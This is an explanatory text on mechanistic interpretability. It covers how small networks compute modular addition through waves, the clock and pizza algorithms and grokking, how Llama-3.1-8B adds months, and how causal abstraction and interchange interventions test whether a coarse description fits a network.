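Networks that learn modular addition are among the most completely explained trained networks, from the weights up to the answer. Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and has to give the remainder of a + b after division by p. There are p possible remainders, so this is a classification into p classes.

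In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that small transformers learn for this task. The algorithm turns addition into rotation around a circle, but they did not explain how the MLP's neurons carry out their part of it. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this for a similar transformer with one layer, 512 neurons and p = 59. It trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers and answers all 3,481 correctly. Its attention is fixed so that a and b always contribute equally, which leaves the non-linear computation to the MLP.

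### Waves in the weights

Multiplying the matrices between the input and a neuron gives one weight for each of the 59 possible input numbers. These are expanded weights like those in InceptionV1, but here they are exact, because there is no non-linear step before the neuron. In order from 0 to 58, they rise and fall in a wave:

weight from number a = r·cos(θa + φ), where θ = 2πk/59

The frequency k is the number of cycles the wave completes in 59 steps. The phase φ shifts the wave sideways, and r sets its height. The neuron's 59 output weights, one for each class, also form a wave.

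Waves suit this task because they repeat, as remainders do. Adding 59 to a number changes neither its remainder nor its place on the wave. The network uses surprisingly few waves, relying on only four frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22) of the 29 possible when p is 59. Finding waves in the weights is not surprising in itself, because the discrete Fourier transform can rewrite any list of numbers as a sum of waves.

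A single weight is just one point on a wave. Nobody could tell what it is for without seeing the other 58.

### Neurons and their phases

Each neuron has one main frequency. In most of the 512 neurons, it accounts for more than 96% of the variance in the sum that enters the ReLU and more than 98% of the variance in the output weights. Since a and b pass through the same weights, the sum is proportional to:

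cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ) = 2·cos(θ(a − b)/2)·cos(θ(a + b)/2 + φ)

The right-hand side separates the difference a − b, which should not affect the answer, from the total a + b, which should. All neurons with the same frequency share the factor that contains the difference and differ mainly in their phases.

If a neuron's input wave has phase φ, its output wave has the same frequency and phase 2φ, so the neuron's weight to class c is proportional to cos(θc + 2φ). For the neurons with frequency 12, a straight line fits this relation with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

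Frequency, phase and height therefore describe a neuron well. Someone who only listed the pairs of numbers that make it fire would probably call it polysemantic, because the pairs look unrelated until they are arranged along the wave.

### What do the neurons of one frequency compute together?

The sum entering each neuron depends on half the angle θ(a + b), but the network needs the whole angle to find the answer. The neurons of one frequency double it between them. Yip and colleagues explain how by treating the neurons as an approximation to an integral:

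∫ ReLU(cos(θ(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(θc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(θ(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

An integral is the area under a curve, and one way to estimate it is to cover the area with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's phase sets the rectangle's position, its activation times its output wave sets the height, and the size of its weights sets the width. Rectangles below the axis count as negative area.

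Five neurons with evenly spaced phases already give a good estimate. Suppose a and b are both 0, so the right class is 0:

| Phase | Activation | Output wave for class 0 | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 72° | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 216° | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.25 |

The heights add up to 0.5 and each rectangle is 2π/5 wide, or about 1.26, so the total area is 0.63. The exact integral is 0.67. If the output phases were equal to the input phases instead of double them, the area would peak at the average of a and b rather than at their sum.

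ReLU can do this because it is the sum of two functions, z/2 and |z|/2. The z/2 parts cancel out across evenly spaced phases, and the |z|/2 parts double the angle. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the exact shape of ReLU hardly matters. They trained a network with p = 23 and replaced its ReLU with other functions. The network still got every answer right with |z| or z², which give the same output for z and −z, but its accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with z or z³.

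#### Checking the account without running every input

When Yip and colleagues ran every input through the trained network, its rectangles differed from the true integral by only 3–5%. Running every input is a good check on the answer, but it doesn't require understanding the network, so they also worked out a limit on the error directly from the weights.

The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so it can't stray far from the top of a narrow rectangle. Adding up the largest possible gaps, with an allowance for phases that are not exactly doubled, gives one limit that holds for every a, b and c. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of weights, rather than to the number of weights times the number of inputs. (This kind of test, in which a better explanation allows a shorter proof, is known as a compact proof.)

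| Frequency | Actual error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The integral account passes because its limits are below 100%, and a limit of 100% or more would be useless. But the limits are at least ten times the actual errors. One reason is that the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues found no quick way to allow for this cancellation.

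### Clock and pizza

The steps so far make up a procedure that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the "pizza" algorithm:

1. Place a and b on a circle, at the angles θa and θb.
2. Find the point halfway between them.
3. Double the angle of this midpoint.
4. Score each class by how closely its angle, θc, matches the result.

On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4. Doubling 4 gives 8, which is 1 on this clock, so 3 + 5 = 1. The midpoint of 2 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, at 0.5. Doubling 0.5 also gives 1, which is correct because 2 + 6 is also 8. The name comes from cutting the disc into slices and checking which slice contains the midpoint.

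The "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles directly by multiplying the coordinates of the points:

cos(θ(a + b)) = cos θa·cos θb − sin θa·sin θb
sin(θ(a + b)) = sin θa·cos θb + cos θa·sin θb

The clock algorithm requires the network to multiply one input by the other. Attention can do this because a head multiplies information from one token by an attention weight that depends on other tokens. The pizza algorithm only needs absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs.

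For each frequency, the two algorithms give class c different scores:

clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)|·cos(θ(a + b − c))

Both algorithms give the right class the highest score, but the pizza's score also depends on how far apart a and b are. If they are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. On the seven-hour clock, with frequency 1, the clock algorithm scores the right class 0.38 above the next-highest classes for both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6. The pizza algorithm's margin is 0.23 for 3 + 5 and only 0.08 for 2 + 6. Other frequencies order the numbers differently around the circle, so a pair that is far apart at one frequency may be close together at another.

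Zhong and colleagues tested for this dependence in two trained networks with p = 59, one with constant attention and one with ordinary learned attention. When they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network's embedding, the pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75.4%. The network was right only 32.8% of the time with this one circle, and 91.4% with three. In the network with learned attention, the scores depended much less on a − b, as expected from the clock algorithm.

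They then trained many networks with mixtures of constant and learned attention, and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention increased. (Papers number this mixture in opposite directions. Fully learned attention has a rate of 1 in Zhong and colleagues' paper but 0 in Yip and colleagues'.)

The scores can be misleading about the procedure, though. The network that Yip and colleagues studied has constant attention and neurons that carry out the pizza algorithm, yet the clock formula fits its scores better (R² of 0.98, compared with 0.86). This is because most neurons also contain a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. That wave adds a term proportional to −cos(θ(a − b))·cos(θ(a + b − c)), which raises the right class's score when a and b are far apart and lowers it when they are close. The term compensates for the pizza algorithm's weakness and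 makes the final scores look like the clock algorithm's.

### From several frequencies to one class

In the clock version, the logit for class c is the sum of one wave for each frequency k:

logit(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

All the waves reach their maximum of 1 at the right class. With p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, that class is 1:

| Class | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | All three frequencies |
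|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right class leads by about 0.38, and softmax gives it a probability of 31%. Adding frequency 2 raises the lead to about 1.60 and the probability to 59%. With all three possible frequencies, the lead is 3.50 and the probability is 85%. Training can raise the probability further by making the weights larger, which scales up all the scores.

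Combining the frequencies helps single out the correct class, class 1, because different wrong classes score close to it at each frequency. The closest are 0 and 2 at frequency 1, and 4 and 5 at frequency 2, so no wrong class scores high at both.

The pizza's dependence on a − b makes this pattern less clean than it appears in the table. He and colleagues derived the scores for an idealised network that uses z² in place of ReLU and has every frequency and evenly balanced phases. These scores have a main peak at a + b and false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 on the seven-hour clock, the false peaks are at 6 and 3. The true peak is still the highest, so the network gives the right answer.

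### One algorithm or two?

Zhong and colleagues concluded that networks can learn qualitatively different algorithms from the same data. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out a single algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

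The original theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Mathematicians call each of these evenly spaced lists a coset.

A prime number such as 59 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so a network can't use exact cosets. But each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Adding the scores from several frequencies picks out the number the groups share, as in the table for p = 7.

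On this account, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of p. McCracken and colleagues proved this for random frequencies of equal strength. For p = 59, their formula implies that five frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct class leads every other by more than a tenth of its own score. If p were a hundred times larger, nine would be enough. In trained transformers and MLPs with learned embeddings, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically.

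However, MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding used every possible frequency. With a learned embedding or another layer, they used only a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

They attribute much of the disagreement to describing networks at different levels. Earlier papers had used "algorithm" for what the neurons of a single frequency do, whereas they use it for the strategy of the whole network. They compare this strategy to a standard search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, the clock and the pizza follow the same strategy but differ in their details.

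Some of this unity comes from the definition. Any wave is positive along an unbroken stretch of its own circle, so a neuron whose input is a wave fires on an approximate coset. The stronger evidence is that the neurons are close to waves. When McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves, most of the networks remained just as accurate. The abstract account also leaves out things that the more detailed ones predict, such as the pizza algorithm's low score for 2 + 6.

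#### A comparison of shapes

Several of the same researchers made a stronger claim in December 2025. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that networks with learned and constant attention are nearly the same even in their details. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and examined the sums entering the first-layer neurons, treating all neurons of one frequency as a single pattern.

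If each neuron has the same phase for a as for b, these patterns form a filled disc of the pizza's midpoints. If the two phases are unrelated, the patterns form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The clock algorithm would produce a circle, which neither case allows. Networks with learned attention and networks with constant attention both produced discs, as did the two trained networks they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues, including the one that was supposed to use the clock algorithm. Only a design that feeds the two embeddings into the MLP side by side produced a torus. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

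This is good evidence that the clock does not describe the first layer's inputs, as long as the neurons are close to single waves. It does not contradict the differences Zhong and colleagues measured in the final scores. The double-frequency waves in Yip and colleagues' network show how pizza neurons can produce clock-like scores, so networks with similar first-layer patterns could still differ at the output.

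### How training produces the waves

Modular addition first attracted attention because of how networks learn it. A network trained on only some of the pairs can soon get all of those right while still failing on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the rest rises sharply, a change researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues used their account of the algorithm to measure its growth inside the network. The waves strengthened gradually while the answers to new pairs were still poor, and the parts that had memorised the training pairs then disappeared. A gradual change in the weights thus produced the sudden change in the answers. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the most complete demonstration of a progress measure, an internal quantity that tracks a mechanism before it affects behaviour. But researchers usually need to understand the finished mechanism before they can define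 such a measure, so they can only apply it in retrospect.

He and colleagues explain why each neuron ends up with one frequency. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. For each frequency, training brings the phase of the output wave into line with twice the phase of the input wave, and the closer the two are, the faster the frequency grows. A frequency that starts out strong and well aligned therefore outgrows the others and eventually dominates the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery because the starting weights largely decide which frequency dominates.

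They also describe grokking as a contest between two forces. Reducing the error on the training pairs makes the network memorise them, using a messy mix of frequencies. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights during training, then removes the weaker frequencies. In their experiment with p = 23, accuracy on new pairs rose while both forces were active, and weight decay slowly completed the process.

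In June 2026, the same team (He, Wang and colleagues) extended the theory to all finite groups, of which modular addition is a simple example. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that each neuron almost surely settles on the group's equivalent of a single frequency. The proof assumes that neurons compute z² and that the network is trained on every possible pair.

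#### A neuron that does not settle on a wave

The result does not hold for every ReLU neuron. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, August 2026) gives a case with one neuron. At the start, the neuron fires only on 0 + 0, and its output weights make the right class less likely. Training can reduce the error by making the neuron fire less, until it stops firing. Its weights then stop changing, because a ReLU neuron that never fires has a gradient of 0.

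The remaining incoming weights single out the number 0. A spike like this contains all frequencies equally, so each one's share is 2/(p − 1), which is a third for p = 7 and about 3% for p = 59. The same thing happens from a range of nearby starting weights, so it can occur by chance. An appendix that Memana developed with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol adds a case in which the neuron stays active but memorises a single pair.

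The counterexample shows that training on modular addition doesn't always turn a ReLU neuron into a single wave. It leaves open whether large networks learn waves, because one neuron can't learn the whole task. It also depends on ReLU being exactly 0 for all negative sums, and it doesn't cover Adam, a widely used training method.

### Why the example may be unusual

The tidy account often needs qualifications, even for networks that learn modular addition. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Of these 100, 78 had closely doubled phases at every important frequency, and 54 had phases spread roughly evenly.

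Zhong and colleagues found more variety when they also changed the attention and the width. Only 34% of their accurate one-layer transformers had embeddings that closely matched circles. For transformers with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

Researchers also had two advantages here that they lack with most networks. They could test every possible input, which is impossible for a language model. And they knew from the mathematics of remainders to look for waves. There is no comparable theory of what a network should compute when it recognises a dog or continues a story.

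### How Llama adds months

Large language models also do a kind of modular addition when they answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary arithmetic, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, but Llama does not get its answer by rotating around that circle, as it would in the clock algorithm.

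The main evidence comes from copying part of the activations at layer 18 from one prompt to another. When the researchers copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to output "February". When they copied from a question about months into an addition problem, Llama output the ordinary sum, or sometimes 100 more than the sum, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but copying them produced different numbers, even though the two sums would be the same point on a circle of 12 months.

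Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons in layer 18. The same neurons work on months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Setting them to 0 reduced Llama's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other MLP neurons in that layer to 0 reduced it only to 86%.

These neurons respond in waves, like those in the small networks, but the waves repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic rather than a 12-month year. For "four hours after 18:00", one group of neurons represents that 22 is even, while another represents that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. When the researchers set only the two neurons for odd and even to 0, Llama gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the correct answer.

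Llama's activations do contain a circle of months, but the circle does not carry out the addition. At the end of the question, where Llama works out the answer, the circle for the resulting month becomes clear only around layers 22–25, after the addition. A researcher who saw the circle and knew about the small networks could easily have inferred the wrong procedure.

Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not look at subtraction, so the mechanism may differ for other models or questions. They also have not worked out how the later layers turn 14 into February. This step seems to cause many of Llama's mistakes. When Llama gave the wrong month, copying its activations into an addition problem still produced the right sum 63% of the time. For "twenty months after October", for example, it could reach 30 and then fail to convert that to June.

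## When is a coarse description true of the network beneath it?

Networks A and B give the same answer to every permitted input, so the description "at least one, but not both" correctly predicts each network's answers, although only Network A works that way. Inspecting the activations is not enough to tell whether a network works as described either, as the example of Llama's circle of months showed. Causal abstraction provides a criterion that makes the description true of Network A and false of Network B.

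### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat a network and a description of it as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. In a network, the variables are the inputs, activations and outputs, and the rules are the weighted sums and non-linear functions. "At least one, but not both" is a causal model with fewer variables:

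A coarse description of a network that compares two on/off inputs might use two intermediate variables, P and Q. P is 1 if at least one input is on and 0 otherwise, while Q is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The answer is "different" if P is 1 and Q is 0, and "same" otherwise.

To compare this high-level model with Network A, we need a map from the network's states to the model's variables. Let P be 1 when h1 is above 0, and let Q be 1 when h2 is above 0. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then applying the map always gives the same result as applying the map and then making the matching intervention on the model:

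map(run(network with intervention)) = run(model with matching intervention)

For example, both hidden neurons of Network A are 0 on the input 00. If we set h1 to 1, the score becomes 1 and the answer becomes "different". The map translates this state into P = 1, Q = 0 and "different". If we start with the model instead, P and Q are both 0 on this input, and setting P to 1 also gives "different".

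*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation doesn't specify where in the network each high-level variable is represented. Researchers therefore often require a constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own non-overlapping group of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example that begins with two copies of Network B's hidden layer, one for each pair of inputs. In each copy, the two neurons together correspond to one variable, "the inputs are equal", which is true when the neurons' activations are equal.

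### Swapping activations between inputs

The result of this comparison depends on which interventions we allow. If we set h1 to 37 and h2 to 1, Network A has a score of 35 and outputs "different", while the high-level model has P = 1 and Q = 1 and outputs "same". But h1 never exceeds 2 on a permitted input, so this disagreement shows little about how the network normally works.

An interchange intervention avoids such values. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, while setting part of it to the value it has on another input, the source. They make the matching swap in the high-level model and compare the two answers. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which they agree:

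IIA = swaps with matching answers ÷ all swaps tested

Each small network allows 32 single-neuron swaps, because there are four bases, four sources and two neurons. Network A passes all of them when h1 stands for P and h2 for Q. It also passes when we take h1 and h2 from two different sources.

The swaps also test whether "at least one" is a fair description of h1, which ablation showed to be a counter. If we run Network A on 01 with h1 taken from 11, the score is 2 instead of 1, but the answer is still "different". In these swaps, changing the count between 1 and 2 never changes the answer. "At least one" is therefore a true description of h1 if the model has to predict only the class, but not if it has to predict the score.

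Network B fails the same test. On the input 00, setting h1 to its value from 01 leaves the output at "same", because h1 is 0 on both inputs. But the high-level model predicts "different", because P is 1 on 01. The right model for Network B has one variable for "the first without the second", matched to h1, and another for "the second without the first", matched to h2. Its output is "different" if either variable is 1.

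| Network | Swaps passed for "at least one, but not both" | Swaps passed for "first only, or second only" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 32 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| B | 20 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

An IIA of 20 out of 32, or 62.5%, overstates how well the wrong model matches the network, because eight of the swaps use the same input as base and source and so can't fail. In the other 24, the model predicts the network's output only half the time.

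Swaps can also reveal differences between a model and its network that no ordinary input would. Suppose we change Network B's model so that it answers "different" only if exactly one of its variables is 1. The two variables are never both 1 on a real input, so the altered model gives the same answers as the original on every real input. But if we run the network on 01 and take h1 from 10, both neurons are on, the score is 2 and the network answers "different", while the altered model predicts "same". The altered model fails only this swap and its mirror image, so it still has an IIA of 94%.

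### Distributed alignment search

The test on Networks A and B was easy because each variable had a neuron to itself. In trained networks, researchers often have to look for variables that are spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds directions in a layer's activation space and swaps only the part of the pattern that lies along them:

new pattern = base pattern + R·Rᵀ·(source pattern − base pattern)

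The columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose R has only one column, (0.6, 0.8), and the base and source patterns are (1, 0) and (2, 1). The base's component along this direction is 0.6 and the source's is 2.0, so we add 1.4 times the direction to the base and get (1.84, 1.12). This new pattern has the source's component along the chosen direction and keeps the base's component along the perpendicular one.

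DAS learns R by training, keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the directions until, after each swap, the network gives the answer the high-level model predicts. Researchers then measure IIA on pairs of inputs they left out of training. Feucht and colleagues used this kind of search in their study of how Llama adds.

A standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used with children and chimpanzees. The network sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural procedure is to check each pair separately and then compare the results. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work failed to find groups of neurons corresponding to these two checks in a trained network, but that a match was found after rotating a layer's activation space.

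### What does partial success mean?

Real networks rarely pass every swap, so researchers use IIA to measure how faithful a description is. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that a score of 70% is hard to interpret, because the high-level model might be mostly right or completely misleading about the network.

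Researchers trained GPT-2-small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then tested several accounts of what each layer had computed so far. The layer might have kept the three numbers separate, or it might have already added a particular pair of them or all three. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for each quantity in 256 dimensions of the residual stream.

The numbers were separate up to layer 4, and only their full sum was left by layer 11. Between those layers, no description that used a partial sum was fully accurate, though adding the first two numbers fitted better than adding any other pair. This is probably because GPT-2's attention can't access later tokens, so the model can use the first number while processing the second but can't yet use the third.

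The account in which a layer contains the full sum passed every swap at every layer, but only because it is trivial. It treats everything up to that layer as a single step from question to answer, so it doesn't explain how the network adds. We could give the same sort of account of Networks A and B by matching each network's whole hidden layer to one variable, "the answer". That account would be true of both networks and would not distinguish them.

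Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure a description's strength, the share of inputs for which it is non-trivial, as well as its faithfulness. They also allow a combined model that uses different accounts for different inputs. To build one, they test the swaps between every pair of inputs under each account, then assign as many inputs as possible to an account while keeping its IIA above a chosen threshold. The remaining inputs go to the trivial model.

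A second test of combining accounts used a task with 64 logical expressions. When the required interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100%, single accounts covered at most half of the expressions, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the threshold was 80%, the single accounts covered all the expressions, so combining them no longer helped.

The wrong account of Network B shows how an exact fit on some inputs can mislead. "At least one, but not both" passes every swap between 00 and 10 and every swap between 01 and 11. If we split the four inputs into these two groups, the wrong account is perfectly faithful within each. It fails only on swaps between the groups, which change the second input. A combined model is more convincing if we have an independent reason to think the network treats the model's groups of inputs differently.

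### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They still required the map to be reversible, so that researchers can translate a layer's pattern into new variables, swap some of them, and translate the result back. They proved that, under five assumptions, such a map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. Networks A and B meet only three of the assumptions:

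| Assumption | Networks A and B |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be counted off in a list | true (there are four) |
| Every layer keeps distinct inputs apart | false |
| In every layer, some pattern leads to each possible answer | true |
| The algorithm's variables fit into the layers in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | false for two variables in two neurons |
| The network solves the task | true |

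Network B gives 00 and 11 the same hidden-layer pattern, which is enough to rule out the wrong account of it. With 00 as the base, the high-level model predicts "different" if P comes from 11 and "same" if P comes from 00. But the network's hidden layer is identical for the two sources, so swapping in either one gives the same result, and one of the predictions must be wrong. No map, however complicated, can fix this. Network A gives 01 and 10 the same pattern, which rules out "first only, or second only" in the same way.

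The protection disappears if we add a third hidden neuron to Network B:

h3 = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2), with an output weight of 0

The new neuron, h3, has no effect on the score, but it takes the values 0, 2, 1 and 3 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The layer now produces a different pattern for each input and has one more neuron than is needed for P and Q. As in the proof, we can build a map that turns each pattern into three copies of h3's value, so the pattern for 00 becomes (0, 0, 0) and the pattern for 01 becomes (2, 2, 2). The first number stands for P, the second for Q, and the third is unused.

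If we take 00 as the base and swap in P from 01, we get (2, 0, 0). No input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any unused pattern. The high-level model predicts "different", so we choose a pattern with a high score, such as h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and h3 = 5. We can do the same for every other new combination. Network B's computation hasn't changed, but it now passes every swap for "at least one, but not both" because the map is a lookup table that supplies the right answers.

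Large networks are more like this enlarged Network B than the original. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring computer rounding, transformers with random starting weights almost surely keep distinct inputs apart. They also found no merged inputs in the small trained networks they examined. ReLU networks can merge inputs, as Networks A and B do, but we can't rely on such merging to rule out a wrong account of a language model.

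#### Can a computer learn such a map?

Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. They compared single neurons, rotations and a reversible neural network, which can learn non-linear maps. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the variables had become hard to find there. With the non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was still over 80% in an untrained network with random weights.

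The language-model experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The high-level model chooses the name using one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers tested four sizes of Pythia model, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but the non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size.

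In the largest model, an eight-layer non-linear map worked almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The IIA of the rotations rose along with the model's accuracy, which seems more sensible. But their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the rotations may have learned part of the task too.

The non-linear maps sometimes failed. One candidate procedure for the equality task was to copy the first object and then work out the answer in one step. No map scored much above 50% for this procedure, probably because the reversible network was too small. The language-model maps also failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences.

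These experiments raise the same problem that control tasks addressed for probes, because a powerful alignment map can learn to carry out the algorithm itself. High interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore good evidence for the coarse description only if the map is too simple to carry out the algorithm.

### When several explanations pass

Even with simple maps, more than one algorithm can fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the study of small XOR networks that found 85 working circuits in one network, also ran interchange interventions. Several different algorithms could reach an IIA of 100% on the same network, and one algorithm could do so in several different parts of the activation space.

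Some of these explanations may be compatible. For example, "at least one" and the count of inputs for h1 in Network A are the same explanation at two levels of detail. The difficult cases are the ones where the explanations conflict.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always resolve conflicts between explanations. Méloux and colleagues report that many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers keep only the smallest faithful ones. They also describe a network with a symmetry that swaps its two minimal explanations, so any preference that respects this symmetry must rank them equally.

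The same problem occurs in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that a study might report as circuits from three families of pre-trained models and tested every subset of each group. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting the neurons to 0 led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other inputs.

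### Restricting the map

The most direct response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. The layers that read a pattern first multiply it by a matrix, so they can easily use a variable that lies along fixed directions. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear maps because a successful match is weaker evidence when the map is more flexible. Linearity also lets researchers measure the size of a change and compare it with the changes that ordinary swaps produce. A swap that needs an unusually large change is more likely to push the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

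Allowing only linear maps could hide real variables. Some small recurrent networks, for example, use the same direction for a symbol at several positions in a sequence and distinguish these by the size of the activation, so no rotation can separate the positions. Geiger and colleagues know of no pre-trained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable in non-linear form, but this may be partly because most researchers use linear methods. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, researchers have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do this.

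Even a linear map can find a false variable. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes features that imitate a variable in the high-level model through a causally unrelated one. In a grammatical agreement task, maps that combined a rotation with another linear step could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone are less flexible, but they failed to find meaningful variables in tasks that needed a more expressive map.

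### Explanations that predict new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different lesson from it. In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that saying a system carries out a computation means very little if we are free to choose how its physical states correspond to the computation's steps. Geiger and colleagues reply that a causal mapping still gives researchers control over the network, because it specifies which intervention will produce each result the algorithm predicts. They therefore accept that a network implements an algorithm under any such mapping, though they add that not every true claim of this kind explains much.

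One example is a circuit for the hierarchical equality task that computes only whether the first pair matches and the final answer, which it works out directly from all four objects. It never checks the second pair separately. However, the second pair matches exactly when the circuit's two values are equal, so a reversible map can turn those values into one variable for each pair. The circuit then counts as checking both pairs and comparing the results. Many people would say that it doesn't really work this way, and Geiger and colleagues attribute that intuition to our standards for a good explanation.

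Under one such standard, part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can be wrong. In Network A, h2 meets all three conditions for "both inputs are on". If we run the network on 01 but set h2 to the value it has on 11, h2 wrongly indicates that both inputs are on, and the network wrongly outputs "same". In the enlarged Network B, h3 carries information about both inputs, but the network doesn't use that information.

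Another standard is whether the description predicts behavior on new inputs. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by checking each pair and comparing the results, they should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. An explanation that relies on a lookup table predicts nothing about arrows, because the table has no entries for them. The failure of Sutter and colleagues' maps on new names is an example of this limitation.

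Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and others in which linear maps passed such a test. Finding an algorithm's variables in a model helped predict how the model would do on variants of a task, such as deciding whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. On this view, the right restriction on maps may depend on the kind of network and task, and researchers will have to find out which maps lead to good predictions.

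### Comparing networks without naming their algorithms

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, published in March 2026, examines whether two networks use the same algorithm, as in the dispute over the "clock" and the "pizza", rather than which algorithm a network uses. It counts two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

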